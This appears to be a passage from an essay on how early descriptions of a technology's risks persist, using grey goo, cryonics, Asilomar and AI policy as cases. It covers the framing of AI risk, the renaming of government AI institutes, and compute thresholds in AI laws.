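In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The press release for it, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), explains that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating robots. Simple robot arms in a factory would be more practical, and an arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Runaway replication was still physically possible, but someone would have to engineer it on purpose, which would be considerably difficult. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that people would use such factories to make powerful weapons in huge quantities, and so start an arms race or a war.

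A week later Drexler wrote in *Times Higher Education* that fear of grey goo had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries. He had expected his readers to feel some discomfort, but he had not expected swarms of tiny robots to dominate the public's idea of advanced nanotechnology, or scientists to protect their own work from the association by denying that his original concepts were possible.

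When asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would still have discussed the risks, because describing only the benefits would have been irresponsible. But he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have started describing desktop factories sooner, so that people imagined something like a bulky printer with rubber feet.

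Drexler is well informed, and it is to his credit that he admitted choosing his words badly. But he also had a reason to blame the catchy phrase "grey goo" for the programme's failure, since that is easier than accepting that the chemistry may not work.

### What the episode damaged

The grey goo episode didn't harm nanotechnology as a whole, so any damage must have been to something narrower. By McCray's figures, federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $115 million in 1997 to almost $1 billion in 2004, and the 2003 act authorized about $3.7 billion more over four years.

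| What might have suffered | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology as a whole | Federal spending grew more than eightfold in seven years. |
| Molecular manufacturing | Congress dropped the feasibility study, and no federal research money followed for years. |
| Research on risks | Congress ordered work on ethics, the environment and self-replicating machines. |
| Debate about weapons and strategic competition | Drexler reports that grey goo crowded it out, and his testimony is the main evidence. |

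Molecular manufacturing, Drexler's own research programme, was the clear loser. But there are at least three other explanations for its exclusion.

Scientific doubt explains much of the resistance to molecular manufacturing. Researchers were already scornful in 1991, nine years before Joy's essay. The "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections were in print by 1997, in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, so nobody invented them to calm the public after the scare. Some evidence from outside the United States also supports this explanation. In comments on Keiper's post, the physicist Richard Jones estimated that Americans did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and wrote that the split between Drexler and the chemists was irrelevant elsewhere. If stigma in America had been the main obstacle, molecular manufacturing should have advanced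 faster in countries without that stigma, but Jones described no such advance. He thought that doing chemistry with the tip of a scanning microscope, one of the closest things to Drexler's idea, had turned out to be harder and less useful than people expected.

Doubt that an idea will work does not so easily explain why a trade group would lobby against a feasibility study. Someone sure the idea won't work has little reason to fear a study, although they may think an official one would make a bad idea look respectable.

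Competition for money better explains the lobbying. A growing programme gave companies and laboratories more to protect, and Smalley thought that talk of dangers threatened public support. The Foresight Institute goes further and attributes his whole attack on assemblers to fear for government funding after Joy's essay, which is hard to reconcile with the objections already being in print in 1997. Still, if grant recipients kept Drexler at a distance because his grey goo scenario might frighten Congress, then the scenario did contribute to his exclusion.

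Smalley's reputation mattered as well. He had won a Nobel Prize, and MIT Technology Review described him as one of the country's most respected chemists and the director of a new $33 million research centre. Drexler chaired a small non-profit. A senator's aide who couldn't follow an argument about reaction chemistry would have had good reason to trust Smalley even if nobody had ever mentioned grey goo.

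Overall, the case that a bad first impression harmed later efforts is partial. One research programme lost a study and perhaps some funding, and the fear of grey goo probably added to existing doubts. The best sign that later advocates suffered is that Drexler could not get critics to discuss his factories without bringing up his robots. But most of those advocates were Drexler and his allies, who were associated with the first impression because they had created it.

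The episode also doesn't fit the definition of a downside risk very well, because without *Engines of Creation* there would hardly have been a molecular manufacturing programme to exclude. McCray thinks Drexler and his colleagues also helped mainstream researchers by bringing nanotechnology to policymakers' attention. The book probably helped its cause overall, though it would probably have helped more if it had given the danger a duller name than "grey goo".

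### How established scientists treated two young fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) studied molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He wanted lessons for philanthropists, and chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it appeared in mid-2016. Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had both grown very slowly. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since cryonics began in the 1960s.

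He found that advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics had provoked scientists in neighbouring fields in the same two ways. They sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they wrote dismissively about the established fields closest to their own, which were chemistry for nanotechnology and cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) for cryonics. The established scientists resented that ideas with little scientific support got more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

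The scientists responded by shutting the newcomers out. For cryonics, Muehlhauser repeats a long list of hostile acts. Cryobiologists organized to call cryonicists frauds, and stopped only when the cryonicists threatened to sue. In their professional societies, they passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and they changed the bylaws to keep out new members with such links. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

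Muehlhauser took most of this from an account by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who he warns "may of course be biased". For nanotechnology, he relied partly on conversations with early advocates that he could not publish. He calls his conclusions rough impressions and is very uncertain whether any of this behaviour affected either field's growth. Doubts about whether the technologies could work might explain all of it.

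Neither provocation involves frightening people. Cryonics had no equivalent of grey goo, yet its advocates were treated even more harshly than Drexler. This suggests that Drexler's relations with chemists would have been poor even if he had given his scenario a less vivid name. He might have gained more by persuading a few chemists to work with him before he wrote for the public.

Other cases in the same study make even this lesson less certain. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars who applied economics to law were at least as rude about scholars in neighbouring fields. One of them recalled colleagues who would study family law for six weeks and then announce that everything in it was "100 percent wrong". Their field still became part of the legal mainstream. They already held university posts, and a conservative foundation later paid for programmes at leading law schools. Animal welfare campaigners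 reached the public first and benefited. Ruth Harrison's popular book on factory farming, *Animal Machines* (1964), led to a British commission whose report influenced later standards. Rudeness and publicity may have done these groups less harm because neither was asking experts to believe in a machine or a medical procedure that nobody had demonstrated.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists had meanwhile shown that a field can warn the public about its own work and still flourish. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire genes that produce a toxin or cause cancer, and then escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including several leaders of the new research, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments,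 such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from animal viruses.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged more dangerous. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines based on this approach.

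The warning did cause political problems. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced bills that many biologists thought far too strict, though none passed. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines as research continued without the feared accidents. American regulators approved the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, in 1982.

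Asilomar doesn't prove that early warnings are safe. The biologists were lucky that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and a serious accident in 1977 might have ended the research despite any earlier agreement. Recombinant DNA was also so useful that it might have survived a much worse first impression.

### What separates the cases, and how much applies to AI

Three differences between grey goo and recombinant DNA seem especially relevant to someone thinking of warning about AI.

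| | Grey goo | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | An engineer with few allies in chemistry, then a software executive | Leading biologists who did the experiments | Mainly philosophers and small non-profits at first, later prominent researchers and company heads too |
| How speculative the harm was | Nobody had built the machine or knew whether it could work | The technique worked, but nobody had seen the harm | The systems exist, but the worst predicted harms have not happened |
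| What rule they proposed | Joy urged a halt to a whole line of research | Postpone named experiments, then match precautions to risk | Many proposals, from voluntary tests to binding laws |

It helped the biologists that they were asking for restrictions on their own work, since nobody could accuse them of ignorance or of attacking a rival field. Their warning also concerned experiments that their readers could already do, so readers could judge the danger without first deciding whether to believe in a new technology. And because the biologists named particular experiments, researchers doing other work could carry on. Drexler could hardly have proposed such a specific restriction in 1986, when there were no assemblers to restrict.

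These differences occur together, so two cases can't show which mattered most. The case of cryonics suggests that being an outsider with an undemonstrated technology can be enough to provoke exclusion, even without an alarming scenario or a demand for regulation.

Warnings about AI have increasingly come from leading figures in the field, as in the Asilomar case. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. After that, critics could no longer dismiss the worry as one held only by people who didn't understand the technology. But Berg's group gave up experiments when it issued its warning, while the AI companies went on building more capable systems, so a listener could take the company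 heads' warning as a boast about their products.

The biologists could also put an agreement into practice more easily, because most of them depended on public grants and the funding agency could require grantees to follow its guidelines. AI companies raise private money and compete with one another, so an agreement among leading researchers does not bind the firms that employ them.

The resemblance to nanotechnology that interested Muehlhauser in 2016 has also weakened. Nobody built an assembler, so nothing forced Drexler's critics to reconsider, and people went on judging the idea by its advocates. AI systems, however, have improved publicly. A legislator who met a tiresome advocate in 2016 can now try the technology herself and consult hundreds of other experts. A bad first impression should therefore fade faster in AI than it did in molecular manufacturing, at least on the question of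 whether powerful systems are possible. She learns much less from using a chatbot about whether a future system could cause a catastrophe. On that question she still has to decide whom to trust, and an early advocate who exaggerated could make it harder for the next one to get a hearing.

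## How early descriptions of AI risk persist or change

Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo" but could not stop people from using it. An early description can outlast its author's belief in it, even if no one has lost credibility. If it points to the wrong culprit or the wrong remedy, later advocates have to work around it. Economists have studied a similar problem in technology, where an early choice sometimes persists after a better one becomes available.

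### Path dependence and lock-in

The best-known example of an early choice persisting is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Typists learned the layout on early typewriters, so employers bought machines that used it, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use even after August Dvorak patented a faster keyboard in 1936.

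In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model of the process. Two kinds of buyers, each preferring a different technology, arrive in random order, and each purchase makes that technology more attractive to later buyers. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead by chance that even buyers who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it. The market is then locked in, possibly to the technology that serves everyone worse in the long run.

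The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that early choices are even harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A firm can profit by offering a better product than its competitors, but few people profit from replacing a poor policy, and it is often hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. Politicians also deliberately make some rules hard to change, to bind their successors.

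An urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball illustrates why early events matter so much. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected final share is 1/2. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share to 2/3. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each colour, the extra ball would have raised it only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

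The expected final share equals the starting share because the expected share stays the same from one draw to the next. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected share after it is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

On average, a head start neither grows nor fades. The extra ball raises the chance that red ends up the majority from 50% to 75% in the small urn, and from 50% to 54% in the large one. An extra ball also has little effect if it is added late. After 98 draws the small urn holds 100 balls, so one more red ball changes red's expected share by less than 0.01.

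The urn model assumes that balls are added one at a time. Adding fifty red balls at once would raise the expected share of red in the large urn to 2/3 as well. A head of government can have a similar effect on a public debate within hours.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often lock-in is harmful. In 1990 they argued that the main evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was a badly designed wartime trial by the US Navy, in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved, and that a government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. They later pointed out that early events often decide between options that are about equally good, such as which side of the road to drive on. In other cases, people choose sensibly given what they know, but another option turns out to be better. A choice is an avoidable mistake only if people could have known of a better option at the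 time and choosing it would have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples of such mistakes were rare.

Their objection about keyboards also applies to descriptions of AI risk. A description that has lasted for twenty years may have lasted because it is good. To show that its persistence has done harm, a critic has to name a better description that people could have used and explain what stopped them from switching to it.

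### Earning to give

When 80,000 Hours began promoting "earning to give" through well-paid jobs, especially in finance, it thought this was a good option but was not confident that it was the best. The group has said that the early publicity fixed the idea in people's minds and that later corrections have not changed this.

80,000 Hours gives five reasons why early messages stick. Public attention is brief, news coverage is reused, and recruits share the original belief. Terms are also hard to withdraw, and 80,000 Hours says it would struggle to abandon "effective altruism", the name of the movement it belongs to, even if it came to dislike it. Finally, organisations find it hard to dismiss colleagues or give up a strategy they know is poor.

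Each news article or recruit makes another of the same kind more likely. Early descriptions also persist because people who pay only brief attention to AI risk don't replace whatever they heard first.

80,000 Hours had been saying for years that most people should not earn to give, but the FTX fraud case made the problem worse by putting the phrase "earning to give" back in the news.

Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, this looks at least partly like an avoidable mistake, since 80,000 Hours had doubts at the time. But the publicity also brought in readers, and a more accurate message might have brought in fewer. 80,000 Hours admits that such effects are hard to notice because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. The case does show fairly clearly that the lock-in was in what thousands of other people remembered, which 80,000 Hours could not change even though it could revise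 its own advice at any time.

### Four descriptions of the problem

People have described the problem with AI in at least four ways, and each one suggests a different culprit and a different remedy.

| Description | Who seems responsible | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | The few companies building the most capable models | Test, limit or pause those models |
| Present harms | Companies and agencies already using AI on people | Regulate discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and job losses |
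| Competition with China | A foreign rival, and anyone at home who slows development | Build faster and keep key technology from the rival |
| "Safety" | Almost anyone who makes or uses AI | Anything from testing for biological weapons to moderating content |

Specialists were writing about extinction from AI long before most people thought about AI policy, but the public heard about other harms first. The communication researchers Nguyen and Hekman analysed thousands of articles published from 2010 to 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Coverage moved away from AI as a research subject or science fiction theme and towards its concrete effects, with more stories about disinformation, surveillance and bias. Readers who encountered the extinction argument in 2023 had therefore probably already read about present harms. The shift also suggests that descriptions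 of AI can change gradually as the technology changes, without anyone directing it.

The two descriptions came into conflict after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research", much as an earlier critic had called Drexler's work "nanoreligion". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess risk in public debate, discusses both articles and replies to the editorial.

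The critics mainly argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Some added that this distraction suits the technology companies. If the critics are right, early advocates who warned of extinction harmed efforts to address those existing harms, as well as putting their own cause at risk.

### What experiments on framing found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten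 real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

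One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance.

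Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. The critics' argument is stronger when it is about limited time and money. A committee with room for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. The experiments measured the public's worries, not how committees and foundations make these choices.

Other experiments have tested whether framing changes support for regulation. In one, from May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read an imitation news article of roughly 400 words, which described either AI's benefits or its risks for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The article on risks made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The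 article on risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not significantly lower it.

The article on risks also lowered people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points, which should interest advocates who rely on the authority of scientists. It also increased agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before they release more AI applications. Because each article combined several arguments, the experiment can't show which ones caused the effects.

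Shorter messages change opinions much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some people a single sentence that mentioned the possible end of humanity. Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no such message and 59% of those who read a sentence about AI's benefits.

All these experiments measured opinions soon after people had read something. Path dependence requires that a first message still matter after people have heard later ones. To test that, researchers would have to give people conflicting messages in different orders and question them again weeks later. If anything, the results are mildly reassuring for anyone who fears lock-in, because if one short article can move public opinion by nearly a point, a later advocate with a better description could presumably move it too.

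### "Safety" becomes "security"

Governments have changed how they describe AI faster than members of the public are likely to. In November 2023 Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The February 2025 summit in the same series, held in Paris, was called the "AI Action Summit". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone treats this change as the best illustration of how quickly political interest rises and falls. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

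On 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising that the institute's work "won't change". But the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

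Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that the institute would study "the most serious risks". These included danger "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name but kept the worry that had led specialists to use it. People concerned with present harms lost more from the renaming, because they no longer had whatever claim they once had on the institute's attention. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, objected to the British institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

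Kyle had a reason to claim continuity, since he needed to reassure both the institute's supporters and its critics. Even so, the episode is hard to describe as lock-in. "Safety" was arguably a poor label, because it covered both biological weapons and offensive speech, and a minister replaced it after fifteen months with very little difficulty.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

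Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. They may both have been right, because an office can keep running the same tests while its superiors care less about the results.

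Events over the next year supported MacKenzie's reading. In August 2024 the old institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention safety in its title, and its opening says that the country leads in AI partly because it refuses "overly burdensome regulation".

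Sixteen months after Vance's speech, a policy that advocates had promoted as a safety measure came back as a security measure. Officials who had never heard of the first institute might have reached the same conclusion by watching what the models could do, so the policy's return doesn't prove that the early description had survived inside government. Whittlestone had expected that a startling new capability or a serious failure could revive interest, and had advised advocates to have proposals ready.

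She also advised them to look for policies that serve a government's existing aims, such as preparing for cyberattacks, but warned against introducing safety measures under a false description. That limit is sensible, because an official who finds out that a "security" proposal was really about something else gets a bad first impression of everyone involved.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

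In July 2025 Trump said at the "Winning the AI Race" summit that he disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a new name, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that on 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the new term also applies to simple systems such as spam filters.

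Official websites changed their wording within weeks. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log kept by a small tracking site, records that on 2 October the administration's main AI website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October it had a new title and did not use "AI" at all. The White House's fact sheet applied the name retroactively, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies".

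Others were slower to adopt Trump's term "superintelligence" (SI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that a State Department page introduced a programme as a "Super Intelligence" effort, then called it "AI" four times. Six of the twelve project descriptions in an Energy Department announcement still used "AI". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". When Trump talked about SI in a television interview in November, the interviewer kept saying "AI".

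This follows the same pattern as earning to give. An office can rename what it controls almost at once, but it can't easily change a word that millions of other people use. Early advocates therefore risk more lock-in from phrases that spread widely than from the name of a programme or institute, and the further a phrase spreads, the harder it is to withdraw.

The order may cause trouble for people who already used "superintelligence" in a different sense. Researchers usually use it to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything, and many warnings about extinction depend on that meaning. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near the level the word originally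 described.

The older description of AI as a race stayed almost the same through all these changes. The menu on the White House website included "Lead the World in AI" in early October and "Lead the World in SI" by the end of the month. Trump said in the November interview that China's president was "all in to SI", and that he himself did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States "in a deep second position".

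Lock-in may explain why politicians still describe AI as a race between the United States and China. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American politicians of both parties have talked about a race for years, so new speeches repeat old ones. But the two countries do compete, and politicians might describe AI as a race even if they were starting afresh. Liebowitz and Margolis's test is hard to apply because people disagree about whether a better description exists. Those who think the race is the main danger consider the description a harmful mistake, and those who fear losing the race consider it accurate.

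Advocates of restrictions have had to make their case in terms of an AI race. They can say that tests protect American systems from foreign spies, or that an accident would set the country back. These arguments may win support for testing, but they are much less useful for defending a pause, because people who believe in the race will see a pause as a proposal to lose it.

The order also left the statutory definition of AI unchanged, because a president can't amend a statute by decree. It gave Trump's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

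## Early AI laws and fixed technical criteria such as compute thresholds

One US legal definition of AI is broad enough to cover spam filters. A law aimed at the few models that might help someone build a weapon needs a much narrower test, and the first legislators to write such a law had to choose one before specialists agreed on how to measure danger. Most American drafters have since used the same compute threshold. If that threshold was a poor choice, it could become entrenched in law.

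### Why the first laws count operations

A rule requiring developers of dangerous models to take reasonable care works best when courts have already decided many similar cases, and in 2023 there were none about advanced AI. With a bright-line rule, such as a compute threshold, a company can tell before training begins whether the law will apply, and a small agency can enforce the rule without first determining what the model can do. Tests of a model's abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

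A compute threshold draws the line at the amount of arithmetic in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. With N parameters and D tokens, total training compute is therefore roughly

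C ≈ 6ND.

A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company can do this calculation before it rents any chips, but N must count only the parameters active for each token. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of 10²⁶.

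### One number in many laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous. The order required the commerce secretary to replace both provisional thresholds with updated technical conditions.

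Six weeks later, European negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American and European policymakers were considering the same few models but chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten.

Almost every later American measure used Biden's compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds it in the California and New York laws, an Illinois bill, and Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. The governor has since signed the Illinois bill, according to 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report on state AI laws. A 2025 federal bill uses the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. So does the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's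 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as legislative text for one part of the June draft.

| Measure | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | None | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it |
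| SB 53, California, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Governor signed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, $500 million for the heavier ones | Discussion draft |
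| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers | House bill |

The popularity of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is weak evidence of its merit. Nobody has shown that danger begins at that level. The, threshold was a power of ten somewhat above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, and the EU's choice of a different threshold suggests that the evidence didn't point to one answer.

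Convenience is a bigger reason why legislators copy an existing compute threshold. Companies' lawyers already understand the test, and a company that operates in several states has to count its compute only once. Agreeing on a number may matter more than which number is chosen, as with the side of the road to drive on. SB 53 writes this preference for agreement into law by requiring the state department that reviews its definitions to align them with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow.

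Compute thresholds also show some path dependence. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but three states put its provisional threshold into law after Trump had revoked it, and members of Congress then borrowed from the states. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, reusing the threshold was a mistake only if a better criterion was available and worth switching to.

### How a fixed line ages

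Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every h months, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP will take

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. At eight months per halving, that is 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a faster rate in January 2025, guessing that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. That is a halving every six months.

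| Time for the required compute to halve | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, performance that required 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would require about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, 37 months later. That amount is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

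These rates may not apply equally to all developers. Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that their experiments on small models, together with other published results, accounted for less than a hundredfold of it. Most of the rest came from changes that help larger models more, so small developers have gained much less than the average rate implies. Ho's team measured efficiency by how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate.

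Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, is a faster way to stay below a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on ten billion tokens of a larger model's answers. The formula gives 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, on top of the small model's original training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used for a separate teacher model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

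A training threshold also misses the compute used to run a model. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model solved more mathematics problems when it worked on them longer. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an answer of 100,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A user who pays for a hundred such answers and keeps the best one may get a result that would otherwise have required a larger model, with no change in training compute.

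Cost thresholds also become outdated as computing prices fall. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what developers got from Nvidia's H100, would need about 70 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. That would cost $139 million at $2 an hour, but at less than about $1.44 an hour the same model would fall outside the bill, even though it would be no safer.

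All of this suggests lowering the threshold, but there is also an argument for raising it, because ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as companies spend more. Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, when that threshold was less than two years old. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on what it is for. A law meant to cover the few most advanced developers needs a threshold that rises as the industry grows, whereas one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to achieve.

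### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds are crude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this initial screening because it is inexpensive to measure, roughly tracks ability, and is known before release. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, for example against a cloud provider's records.

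Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that better efficiency helps the largest developers as well as small ones. The companies with the most compute will therefore usually discover a new dangerous ability first, and others will reach it later at lower cost. A law that covers only the leaders can still give everyone else a warning and some time to prepare, even as its compute threshold ages, but it can't do much about the cheaper models that follow.

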